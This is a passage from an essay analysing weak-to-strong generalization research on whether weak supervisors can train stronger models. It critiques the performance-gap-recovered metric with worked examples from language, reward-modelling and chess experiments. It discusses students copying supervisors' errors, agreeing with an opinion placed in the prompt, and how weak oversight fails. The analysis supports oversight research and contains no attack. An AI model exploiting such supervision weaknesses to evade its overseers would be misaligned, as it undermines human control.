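Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there would be no gold labels for work that people can't judge. They allow themselves gold labels for scientific and evaluation purposes, in an experiment that stands in for that situation. They also say that they checked their student models against gold labels many times while developing their methods, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout.

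This reply is fair up to a point, since researchers need known answers to compare training methods. But using the better method on tasks without known answers is still partly the leap of faith that Leike described. Burns and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can reliably estimate a model's errors without labels.

Using the best available human labels as gold would not help. A ceiling model trained on them might only learn to reproduce human judgments, mistakes included. A student would then lose points where it was right and people were wrong.

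The second measure in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, the outperforming ratio, can be computed without a ceiling model. Developers with a few gold labels and plenty of unlabelled data could train a weak supervisor on the gold labels and have it label the rest for a strong student, or train the strong model directly on the gold labels. The ratio is the error of the directly trained strong model divided by the error of the student. The student is better if the ratio is above 1, but if it is below 1, direct training gives a better model and uses less computing power.

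The researchers derive both measures from a simplified model of fine-tuning in which the errors come mainly from noise in the gold labels. Each model relies on a limited number of features: W for the weak supervisor and S for the strong model, with an overlap of K. There are n gold labels and N weak labels. Leaving out smaller terms, the errors are proportional to:

- Supervisor: W ÷ (n − W − 1)
- Strong model trained on the n gold labels: S ÷ (n − S − 1)
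- Student: [K + (S ÷ N) × (W − K)] ÷ (n − W − 1)
- Ceiling, trained on gold labels for all the data: S ÷ (n + N)

The student learns its supervisor's noise in the features they share, but noise in the supervisor's other features is effectively random for the student, so it averages out as N grows.

In their simulations, the researchers set W to 200 and S to 100 and varied the overlap. With 300 gold labels and 10,000 weak labels, the formulas give a PGR of 0.95 and an outperforming ratio of 4.2 when the overlap is 10. When the overlap is 90, PGR and the ratio are both about 0.55, so the student makes about 1.8 times as much error as the same model trained on the 300 gold labels, despite its respectable-looking PGR. In the researchers' own simulations with an overlap of 90, the student also beat its supervisor but not the directly trained model.

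The ImageNet students probably fail this test too. AlexNet learned from ImageNet's training set, so the fair comparison is a DINO probe trained on those labels. Probes trained on only 40,000 gold labels already beat both students. Unless more labels make a probe worse, the ratio is at most 0.92 for the ResNet-50 student and 0.70 for the ViT-B/8 student.

A defender of the experiment can reasonably answer that, in the analogy with superhuman AI, AlexNet stands in for a human and its training for everything that person has learned, which nobody could hand over as a set of labels. The outperforming ratio is more useful to, for example, a hospital that has 500 scans labelled by specialists and wants to know whether weak labels for its other scans would help. The hospital would still have to set aside some of the specialists' labels for testing, because measuring either model's error requires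 correct answers.

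## Twenty-two language datasets and ChatGPT reward modelling: how the choice of task sets the score

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues ran the same basic procedure on several kinds of task, using the same family of models. With their largest students, plain training on weak labels recovered about half of the gap on a collection of language datasets, but roughly a tenth on the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. A PGR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which task it comes from.

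### Half of the gap on one task and a tenth on another

The language collection consists of 22 datasets that were already popular for testing models. Some test reading comprehension, common sense or simple science. Others test whether a model can tell if a film review is positive or if two sentences mean the same thing. Four come from ETHICS, a set of moral scenarios. Burns and colleagues converted the datasets to yes/no questions. Whenever one answer made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped items until both answers were equally common.

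Plain training on weak labels, or "naive" fine-tuning, recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

In reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two replies a person preferred, naive training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in compute, PGR almost never exceeded 20%.

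The yes/no format can't explain the difference, because reward modelling is also a choice between two options. Early stopping explains little of it. The researchers stopped training early on the language tasks, using agreement with held-out weak labels to decide when, but not on reward modelling. When they stopped reward-model training at the best point, as judged by gold labels, PGR rose by only about 5 percentage points.

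A more likely explanation is that the models were more familiar with the language material. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that questions like those in SciQ, a science dataset, appear in the pretraining data in some form. On many of the seven datasets where they tried prompting, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning. Pretraining probably helps less in predicting which of two replies a particular rater preferred, especially if the choice was partly a matter of taste. This is a conjecture, since Burns and colleagues list the difference between the two results as an open question.

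If the conjecture is right, it favours the elicitation reading. Someone who takes PGR as a measure of alignment would have to believe that the same kind of model follows its supervisor's intent about five times as well on quizzes as on chat. That is possible under Leike's definition, which applies to one task at a time, but then a high score on quizzes would be weak evidence of alignment on other tasks.

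### How the confidence loss works

The paper's best-known figure comes from training with a modified objective, the confidence loss. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In their introduction, however, Burns and colleagues write that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when trained naively on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% with the confidence loss. The gain is therefore about 30 points or about 55, depending on the baseline.

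For each item, the loss is:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, w is the supervisor's probability, and h is the student's own prediction rounded to 1 or 0. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's probability matches the target. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. The formula is equivalent to training the student on a single blended target, (1 − α) × w + α × h.

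Suppose the supervisor puts the probability of yes at 0.2 and a large student puts it at 0.7. Naive training would pull the student towards 0.2. With α at 0.75 and the student's prediction rounded up to 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, so the student becomes more confident in its answer. This helps only if that answer is correct. The extra term gives more weight to the student's existing prediction and adds no new information about the supervisor's goal.

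The rounding also depends on the other items in the training batch. The researchers set the cut-off for each batch so that exactly half of the student's predictions were above it, rather than fixing it at 0.5. If the student leans towards yes on nearly everything and the cut-off is 0.75, its prediction of 0.7 counts as a no, and the target becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.05.

This rule relies on half of the answers being yes, which is true of these datasets because the researchers balanced them. In a set of 10,000 code files of which 50 contain a backdoor, the rule would round the student's predictions to "backdoor" for about 5,000 files. Burns and colleagues note that for unbalanced data the cut-off should come from the supervisor's predictions, but a poor supervisor may misjudge how common backdoors are. They add that balancing is practical only for classification with few classes. It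 could not be used for an assistant that writes essays, because essays do not fall into a short list of classes.

This assumption accounts for only part of the improvement. Burns and colleagues report that balancing had a small or neutral effect for most datasets and model pairs, although it helped significantly in a few settings. The headline figure depends more on the form of the task, which gives the student a definite answer to round to. Some simpler confidence losses gave negative results when the classes were highly unbalanced or the researchers left out the balancing step. The team also tried a version that multiplies the supervisor's and the student's probabilities, which might be adapted to written answers. It beat naive training on two language tasks but did much worse than the main confidence loss.

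The benefit of the confidence loss also varied by model. Smaller students did slightly worse with it, and on some datasets it lowered performance when the supervisor and student were close in size.

### Preparing the student with reward data

The method that helped with reward modelling was generative fine-tuning, which adds training on the text of the conversations without the raters' preferences. Burns and colleagues expected it to make the relevant concepts more salient, because earlier research found that a model trained on the text of online reviews develops a clear internal representation of whether a review is positive.

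This step alone raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, even against the higher ceiling. When Burns and colleagues also used gold labels to choose when to stop training, PGR reached about 30 to 40%, which would make reward modelling competitive with the language and chess tasks. But they call this kind of early stopping "cheating", because it uses answers the student is not supposed to have. Without it, PGR was closer to 20 to 30%.

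Some of the gain may have come from the replies themselves. People or stronger models wrote some of them, so the student could have learned from writing better than its own, a possible leak that Burns and colleagues acknowledge. But the text also included the replies that raters ranked worst, so it did not directly reveal the raters' preferences.

PGR rose when the student received this extra training, even though the supervisor's labels stayed the same. The most likely reason is that the student had learned more about the material, which again fits elicitation. The result would be hard to explain if PGR mainly measured how readily the student followed its supervisor.

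### Averaging PGR across tasks

A score for 22 datasets also depends on how researchers combine the results. Suppose that on task A the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 90%, so PGR is 0.33. On task B the three scores are 80%, 84% and 85%, so PGR is 0.80. The mean of the two PGRs is 0.57, but pooling the gains, 14 points out of a possible 35, gives a PGR of 0.40.

The mean gives both tasks equal weight, although the student on task B had only 5 points to recover. The pooled score gives every point equal weight, so it depends mostly on task A, which has a gap of 30 points. The pooled score is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much accuracy is lost by training on weak labels. The mean is better for judging how the method does on a typical task, but only if the gaps are wide enough to measure.

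Burns and colleagues used the median, which protects the result against a few extreme values but can hide many failures. If 12 of 22 datasets had a PGR of 0.8 and the other 10 had a PGR of 0, the median would be 0.8 and the mean 0.44. Burns and colleagues plotted the results for every dataset but replaced the names with numbers for confidentiality. Readers can see that the results vary, but not whether the moral scenarios did better or worse than the film reviews.

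The choice of average can even change the sign. In 2026, Le and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B to supervise Qwen3-8B on six public datasets of human and AI preferences. These are their results for naive training, when the test data came from the same dataset as the training data:

| Dataset | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Student's gain | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.74% | 72.68% | 79.23% | −3.06 | 3.49 | −88% |
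| Anthropic Helpful | 71.05% | 71.50% | 71.31% | 0.45 | 0.26 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 76.97% | 76.56% | 77.43% | −0.41 | 0.46 | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 71.80% | 73.28% | 72.72% | 1.48 | 0.92 | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97% | 88.79% | 88.05% | 0.82 | 0.08 | 1,025% |
| RAIL | 89.31% | 88.80% | 91.98% | −0.51 | 2.67 | −19% |

The mean of these PGRs is 194%, the median is 71% and the pooled score is −16%. The pooled score is the most sensible, because the students were less accurate than their supervisors on average. The mean is so high mostly because of PKU-SafeRLHF, where the gap of 0.08 percentage points is about one test item out of 1,222. Le and colleagues warn about this effect.

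### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI tested how well the language results replicate with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. Its 25 datasets were OpenAI's 22, with SciQ counted twice (with and without supporting evidence), and two more. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that had a performance gap to recover.

Three of the four datasets the paper set aside are from ETHICS, so PGR could not measure anything on most of the moral judgements in the collection, which are among the tasks closest to alignment.

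EleutherAI used ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A model that gives every correct item a probability of 0.9 and every incorrect item 0.6 has a perfect ROC AUC of 1, but its accuracy on a balanced test is only 50% if anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. ROC AUC is suited to measuring how well a model can tell correct items from incorrect ones, but it may miss some of the benefit of a training method that helps the student place its cut-off correctly.

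To improve on the basic method, the team repeatedly trained a fresh copy of the student on the previous student's predictions, but this gave no reliable gain. It also tried to find bad labels by training simple classifiers on the student's internal activations. Dropping the labels that differed most from the classifiers' predictions, or replacing the labels with those predictions, did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training.

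The confidence loss was the one possible exception. It beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but two tests of effect size gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the evidence is weak. A fair coin would land heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses only about once in 75 tries. The confidence loss's shortfalls on the other five datasets must therefore have been fairly large compared with its gains on the 16.

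This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 80%. EleutherAI estimated where its models would fall on OpenAI's chart, assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters, and found that the confidence loss made little difference at that scale in OpenAI's results too. OpenAI's large gain appeared only with much bigger differences in compute, which EleutherAI did not test.

### Results with newer models and written answers

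Reward modelling no longer reliably gives a low PGR. When Le and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B to supervise Llama 3.1 8B on the same six datasets, naive training had a positive PGR on every one, from 32% to 146%. The pooled score was 84%, compared with roughly 10% in OpenAI's experiments. The Llama models had been trained to act as assistants, whereas OpenAI's were base models, so the Llama student may have started out better at predicting which replies people like. The datasets also differ, and the gaps were only 2 to 5 points wide, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure progress since 2023.

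The confidence loss has also been less impressive in recent work. Across both model families, it beat naive training in 6 of Le and colleagues' 12 comparisons on the original datasets. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested text classification on data that differed from the training data, with a gap of about 4 points between supervisor and ceiling:

| Training method | PGR, Llama 3.2 1B supervising Llama 3.1 8B | PGR, Qwen2.5 0.5B supervising Qwen2.5 7B |
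|---|---|---|
| Naive | 11% | 30% |
| Confidence loss | 0.5% | 18% |
| RAVEN, with three supervisors | 75% | 86% |

A Bayesian method that also used three supervisors had PGRs of −29% and −43%. On the same task, the choice of method therefore changed PGR by more than 100 points but the student's accuracy by less than 6 points.

There is less evidence on tasks where the model writes its answer. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) asked small models from the GPT-1 and GPT-2 generation to continue a text, and scored the toxicity of the results with an automated tool. The average toxicity was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. Lower is better here, but the formula still works and gives a PGR of 0.63. The researchers report 0.37, which is the share of the gap that remained.

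They also tested the models on recognising unsafe prompts. Combining several supervisors by vote raised the student's score from 75.0% to 75.4% but lowered its PGR from 0.181 to 0.174, because the supervisor improved slightly more than the student. A developer who chose methods by PGR would therefore reject voting, even though it produced the better safety classifier.

When models write solutions to mathematics problems, the choice of test questions also affects the PGR. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* compares a test of 500 problems with one of 5,000. The supervisor solved 11.4% of the smaller set and 9.3% of the larger one, while the ceiling model solved 19.6% and 20.1%, so the gaps were 8.2 and 10.8 points. A student that solved 16% of both would have a PGR of 0.56 on the smaller test and 0.62 on the larger.

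The relationship with model size has held up better. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements in alignment training when a 7B model supervised another 7B model than when a 1.5B model did. This matches OpenAI's finding on the language tasks that students do better with stronger supervisors. The pattern isn't encouraging for the plan to supervise superhuman models, because the supervisor would be much weaker than the student.

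### Is a positive score the real finding?

A defender of these experiments can answer that they were meant to show that PGR is positive, not to establish its exact value. Burns and colleagues found a positive PGR in almost every setting they tried, and EleutherAI then found one on every dataset it could measure.

This is a good reply to anyone who doubts the phenomenon exists. The sign of PGR is also much more robust than its size, because PGR is positive exactly when the student beats its supervisor, for any ceiling above the supervisor. But the sign is less consistent than it was in 2023. Three of the six Qwen students in the table did worse than their supervisors, although all six Llama students did better.

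Variation in PGR between tasks is better evidence of whether it measures alignment or elicitation than a positive score is, because a positive score is expected either way. If PGR mostly reflects elicitation, it should be high on tasks whose material the student model has already learned, and it should rise as the student learns that material better. The results from the language tasks and generative fine-tuning both fit this prediction, though neither was a controlled test of it.

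The size of the score also matters because OpenAI's plan needs a reward model good enough to train an assistant. A reward model that recovers 10% of the gap is better than its supervisor but still makes most of the mistakes that better labels would have prevented. Burns and colleagues therefore concluded that naive human supervision would not be enough to align superhuman models. EleutherAI argues that because results vary so much with the task and model size, developers would need to check how a model had generalised, using more reliable answers than ordinary human supervision provides.

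## Chess puzzles: what is missed by measuring from the supervisor

PGR uses the supervisor's score as its baseline, so it doesn't account for what the student could do before training. In Burns and colleagues' chess puzzle experiments, some students performed worse after training than before it.

### The chess experiment

The puzzles came from the chess website Lichess. Each puzzle consists of a position and the best moves that solve it. The models had to write the first move, which counted as correct only if it matched the published solution. Each weak label was the single move that the supervisor rated most likely, not a set of probabilities. Each supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles, its student trained on the supervisor's answers to another 50,000, and the test used 5,000 more.

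The models already had some chess ability from pretraining, where the data included games by players rated 1800 or above on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. Burns and colleagues presented each puzzle in the same format as those games, as a list of the moves leading up to the position. But the task was to find the best move, whereas the games recorded the moves people played.

PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It rose with supervisor size and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose. The students' accuracy levelled off as they grew, and the largest ones may even have done slightly worse than smaller ones. Closer copying of the supervisor doesn't explain this, because larger students agreed with their supervisors less often.

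### A positive score for a harmful lesson

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues compared the chess students with a zero-shot baseline, the score the same model gets from prompting alone. The chess games in the pretraining data made this baseline strong, and it improved with model size. Training on labels from much weaker supervisors left some students below this baseline.

PGR can be positive even when the student does worse than the large model does from a prompt. Suppose the supervisor solves 40% of the puzzles, the large model solves 60% from a prompt, and the ceiling is 80%. If the student solves 55% after training on the supervisor's labels, PGR is (55 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 37.5%.

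- Counted from the supervisor: (55 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.375
- Counted from the zero-shot baseline: (55 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = −0.25

A PGR of 0.375 looks like a modest success, but the training cost the model five puzzles in every hundred.

The untrained model in this example has a PGR of (60 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40), or 0.5. A student with a PGR below 0.5 has therefore lost ability in training, and one with a PGR of 0.6 has gained only 0.1 from the labels.

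PGR can also understate the effect of training if the student starts below its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* gives the example of a student that starts at 60%, learns from a supervisor at 70% and reaches 75%. With a ceiling of 80%, PGR would be 0.5, although the student would have closed three quarters of the gap between its starting point and the ceiling.

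The zero point matters on both readings of the score. If PGR is meant to measure elicitation by weak labels, it shouldn't include ability that a prompt can elicit without them. If it is meant to measure alignment, a student that drops from 60% to 55% has moved away from what the researchers wanted, yet its score is positive.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) suggests how training could do this damage. In its simplified theoretical model, the student has already learned a hard skill that is useful across many tasks, and the supervisor teaches it an easier, specialised one. The student can end up with both, but too much training on the supervisor's labels can make it forget the hard one. The chess students went through their data five times without early stopping, while the language students went through theirs twice and could stop early. Forgetting could therefore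 plausibly explain the chess results, but this is still a conjecture.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Because PGR was higher across small gaps than large ones, Burns and colleagues tried replacing one big step with several small ones. This is bootstrapping, an old idea in alignment in which people align a slightly superhuman model, use it to align a smarter one, and continue from there. In the chess version, the supervisor labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which then labelled puzzles for a still larger one. Each chain had two intermediate models before the final student, and each round used 50,000 new puzzles.

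On the chess puzzles, bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the larger students, and accuracy kept improving with student size. In early experiments, it gave only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues think this makes sense because PGR did not fall on those tasks as the gap between supervisor and student widened.

A higher PGR from bootstrapping could mean that the student gained more from its labels or only that it lost less of its earlier ability. In the example, a bootstrapped student that solved 60% of the puzzles would have a PGR of 0.5 instead of 0.375, even though it solved just as many before training.

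### Training on easy puzzles

The zero-shot baseline also mattered in a chess experiment that had no weak supervisor. Human overseers may be able to label easy problems reliably but not hard ones, so Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles and tested them on harder ones. Lichess rates puzzles by treating each attempt as a game between the puzzle and the player, so puzzles that strong players fail get high ratings. The researchers counted puzzles rated 2000 and above as hard, and tried upper limits for "easy" from 800 to 1300.

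Across the whole test set, the models trained on easy puzzles beat the zero-shot baseline, even when they had seen nothing rated above 800. They often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than their training data, up to a rating of 1500 or more. But on the hard puzzles they did about as well as the prompted model, or slightly worse.

The ratings measure difficulty imperfectly here. They reflect the whole solution, although the models predicted only the first move, and a puzzle that is hard for people may be easy for a model. Still, the result is discouraging for human oversight of superhuman models, because developers would most need the training to carry over to problems that people can't label.

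### Supervision gap recovered

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied the same easy-to-hard problem with a score that starts from the untrained model. They call it supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) ÷ (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are scores for the same model on hard test questions. "Easy" is its score after training on easy questions with correct answers, "hard" is its score after training on hard ones, and "unsupervised" is its zero-shot score. Training here includes putting worked examples in the prompt. Hase and colleagues used the unsupervised score as the zero point because a strong model with no supervision can greatly outperform a weaker supervised one, as it did in their experiments.

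With up to ten examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B had an SGR of between 70% and 100% on six measures of difficulty, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps. For instance, high-school science and mathematics questions helped it with college questions almost as much as other college questions did. Smaller versions of the model had similar SGRs. SGR fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions, from 74% with eighth-grade questions to 57% with third-grade ones.

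Some of these estimates are very imprecise. On the college questions, SGR was 0.97 with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.59. On StrategyQA, which has general-knowledge questions that take several steps of reasoning, it was 0.72 ± 0.93, which is compatible with no benefit. The result for grade-school science, 0.96 ± 0.10, is much more precise.

SGR subtracts the performance that a plain prompt can elicit, so a positive value means that the labelled examples improved on it. On the grade-school science questions, the model got 85.9% right with no examples and 91.8% with ten drawn from the whole dataset. Supervision could account for about six points, and the rest came from pretraining.

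But SGR can't separate what the examples taught from what they elicited. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the same model's accuracy rose from 4.8% with no examples to 56.2% with eight. Eight examples can't have taught it arithmetic, so nearly all of the gain must have come from elicitation. Hase and colleagues likewise conclude that easy data draws out knowledge the model already has, and don't claim it teaches entirely new skills. They also found that accuracy varied with the difficulty of the examples even when the format was the same, so learning how to format answers can't fully explain the gains.

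SGR also does not measure how a student handles a supervisor's mistakes, because the labels are normally correct. In a separate test, Hase and colleagues added errors to the labels, assuming that people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results on the college test than training on hard ones.

### Scoring the same students from both zero points

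*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a score called Recovery, which uses the untrained student as its baseline. It also lists the supervisor's accuracy, so PGR can be calculated for the same models. The table gives results for plain training on weak labels, averaged over five sets of multiple-choice questions about science and social situations. The supervisor was OLMo2-1B for the OLMo2 students and Qwen3-0.6B for the Qwen3 students.

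| Student | Supervisor | Student before training | Student after training | Ceiling | PGR before training | PGR after training | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6% | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

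OLMo2-13B gained less than one point from its training, yet its PGR is 0.83. The two OLMo2 students have almost the same PGR, but the smaller one benefited four times as much when measured by Recovery. These PGRs are probably higher than a standard experiment would give, because the supervisors had no training on the task and PGR was therefore measured from a low baseline.

The choice of zero point also affects how much better one training method looks than another. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a "trust function", a small network that estimates from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label is correct. It learns this from correct answers to a different dataset, and the student then trains only on the labels the trust function rates highest. This brought OLMo2-13B to 80.9%. PGR rose from 0.83 to 0.99, while Recovery rose from 0.12 to 0.96. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler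 filter, which kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident in. On language tasks and chess, it helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%.

### When the zero-shot baseline is misleading

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used Lichess puzzles. Every model scored 0.0% on these before training, so Recovery is the student's score divided by the ceiling. After plain training, OLMo2-13B solved 38.3% of the puzzles, while its supervisor scored 28.5% and the ceiling was 54.5%. Its Recovery was 0.70, but its PGR was 0.38.

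The models probably knew some chess even though they scored 0.0% zero-shot. Qwen3-14B reached 38.1% after training on labels from a supervisor that solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, and 39.9% after training on correct labels. Labels from such a poor player are unlikely to have taught it much about good moves. It more likely learned from them what kind of answer to give, and used chess knowledge from pretraining. If so, Recovery counts performance that a better prompt might have elicited as a gain from supervision, because the zero-shot baseline depends on the prompt, just as the ceiling depends on the training method.

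These chess results also differ from OpenAI's in that PGR did not fall steadily as the Qwen3 students grew. It was 0.94 for the 1.7B student, 0.68 for the 4B, 0.89 for the 8B and 0.95 for the 14B. Bootstrapping with plain training raised the 14B model's score by only one point, to 39.1%. Bootstrapping with the trust function raised it to 48.2%, well above the 40.0% it reached with an equal number of correct labels.

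Most of the trust function's advantage came from the choice of puzzles, but part of it came from flaws in the gold labels. Where the supervisor's trusted moves differed from the official solutions, a chess engine often rated the supervisor's moves higher. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced those moves with the official ones, which changed under 5% of the labels, the students did slightly worse at every size tested.

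For some decisions, the supervisor's score is still the right baseline. A doctor who has trained a diagnostic model on her own labels needs only the sign of PGR to decide whether to trust its judgement over hers. But to decide whether to spend weeks labelling scans, she needs to know how well the model would do without her labels.

Burns and colleagues conjecture that familiar pretraining material helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning. Superhuman tasks may have no such material, so fine-tuning on weak labels might do better relative to prompting than it did in chess. Testing that would require a zero-shot score alongside PGR, preferably on a task that the pretraining data does not cover.

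## Weak labels with the same accuracy and different mistakes

The PGR formula includes the supervisor's accuracy but not which mistakes it makes, although some mistakes are much easier to copy than others. A student that beats its supervisor may have learned the task behind the labels, or the mistakes may have been too hard for it to copy. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues examined how much this matters by changing the mistakes in the weak labels while keeping the labels' accuracy fixed.

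### Six sets of labels with one error rate

They began with the labels of a real weak model. They then made five artificial sets with the same error rate, by taking the gold labels and flipping enough of them. Each time they chose the items to flip in a different way:

- at random
- the longest items
- the shortest items
- the items on which the strong ceiling was least confident
- the items on which the ceiling was most confidently correct

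PGR varied widely between the sets because it depends on which labels are wrong. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, about 70% are right for every kind of question. A student that cannot tell which labels are wrong does best by giving the right answer to every question with 70% confidence, and its PGR can approach 1. If the flipped labels are instead those of the longest questions, the rule "answer short questions correctly and long ones incorrectly" fits every label. A student that learns this rule scores 70%, the same as its supervisor, so its PGR is 0.

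The kind of mistake also affected the course of training. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often improved at first and then began to pick up its errors. This happened much faster with flips on the longest items. With random flips, students often kept improving until the end. Burns and colleagues point out that it is trivial to choose errors that give good results, but that random errors are very unlike the ones people would make when supervising a superhuman model.

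The researchers wanted the same task done in all six sets. If performance gap recovered measures alignment, then the same student follows its supervisor's intent well when the supervisor's errors are random and badly when they fall on long questions.

### Mistakes the student can reproduce exactly

A simpler experiment controlled the student's ability to copy its supervisor. Burns and colleagues ran the science questions in SciQ through a mid-sized model and recorded its internal features. They trained linear probes on 10,000 items, each using only the first n features, where n was a few hundred or some other number. These probes then acted as supervisors and labelled another 13,000 items. A student that uses more features than its supervisor can always reproduce it exactly by ignoring the extra ones.

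The students barely improved on their supervisors and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right, so they were learning the supervisors' errors. Students trained instead on gold labels that had been randomly flipped to match the supervisors' accuracy were much more accurate than their labels.

In a third version, the researchers added random noise to the labels of a probe with 300 features. A student with all the features reached roughly the accuracy the probe had before the noise was added, so it filtered out the noise but did no better than the probe.

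Suppose the probe is right 75% of the time, the noise lowers its labels' accuracy to 65%, and the ceiling is 85%. A student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.5, with the noisy labels as the baseline, even if it has only learned to predict what the probe would say without the noise.

### Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt

Burns and colleagues then made the supervisor's predictions as easy to copy as they could. They ended every prompt with either "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?", depending on what the supervisor had predicted.

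| Training method | Average PGR, original prompts | Average PGR, supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The added sentence made the labels trivial to predict without removing any of the student's knowledge or changing the labels' accuracy. That was enough to eliminate almost all of the gain. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

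One can fairly object that the test taught the students to agree with whatever opinion they were shown. The label matched that opinion in every training example, so a sensible person might also conclude that the job was to agree. But the objection applies beyond this test, because whenever a student can predict its supervisor perfectly, agreeing with the supervisor fits the labels better than being right does.

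### Student-supervisor agreement

Researchers can look for copying directly by measuring agreement, the share of test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer.

Suppose a supervisor gets 60 of 100 yes/no items right, and two students trained on its labels each get 70 right. The first student is right on 55 of the supervisor's 60 correct items and 15 of its 40 mistakes, so it agrees with the supervisor on 80 items. The second is right on 45 of the 60 and 25 of the 40, so it agrees on 60 items. With a ceiling of 80%, PGR is 0.5 for both students, though the first repeats 25 of the supervisor's mistakes and the second repeats 15.

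A perfect student would agree with this supervisor on exactly 60 items. If agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the two must share some errors. Burns and colleagues found that agreement between naively trained students and their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, on all three kinds of task and at every model size.

They also found that larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller students did. This surprised them, because the training rewards agreement and a larger model has more capacity to fit the supervisor's labels. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. Earlier distillation research similarly found that it is hard to train one model to match another's predictions.

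The confidence loss further reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor, mainly on items the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the cases where this loss helped most, the student agreed with the gold labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on.

On yes/no tasks, though, this measure can't distinguish mistakes the student copied from the supervisor from mistakes it made on its own, because each item has only one wrong answer. So a larger student that knows more will appear to copy less. Chess is a better test because a puzzle has many wrong moves, and larger students agreed with the supervisor less there too. But agreement in chess includes shared correct moves as well as shared mistakes.

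### Stopping before the student learns the errors

Changes in students' accuracy during training are better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Memorising repeated items cannot explain the fall, so the student was probably learning to predict the supervisor's errors.

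To estimate how much PGR is lost when students copy their supervisors' mistakes, Burns and colleagues used gold labels to choose when to stop training. This raised PGR by about 5 points on reward modelling. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by about 15 points compared with training to the end, and by about 10 points compared with stopping according to held-out weak labels. When the gap between supervisor and student was large on the language tasks, stopping by gold labels instead of weak labels added 15 points for naive training but only about 5 for the confidence loss, which suggests that the loss prevents some of the copying. The researchers note that their best accuracies may be slightly too high, since picking the best of many noisy measurements favours lucky ones.

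Theoretical work has reproduced the pattern in small networks. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a simple image-style network supervising a slightly more complex one. When data were abundant, the student corrected its supervisor's labels early in training, but further training could make the student worse. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) found that, under some conditions, a student's error scales as the square of its supervisor's. With other stopping times or target functions, the improvement was smaller or disappeared.

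### The human simulator

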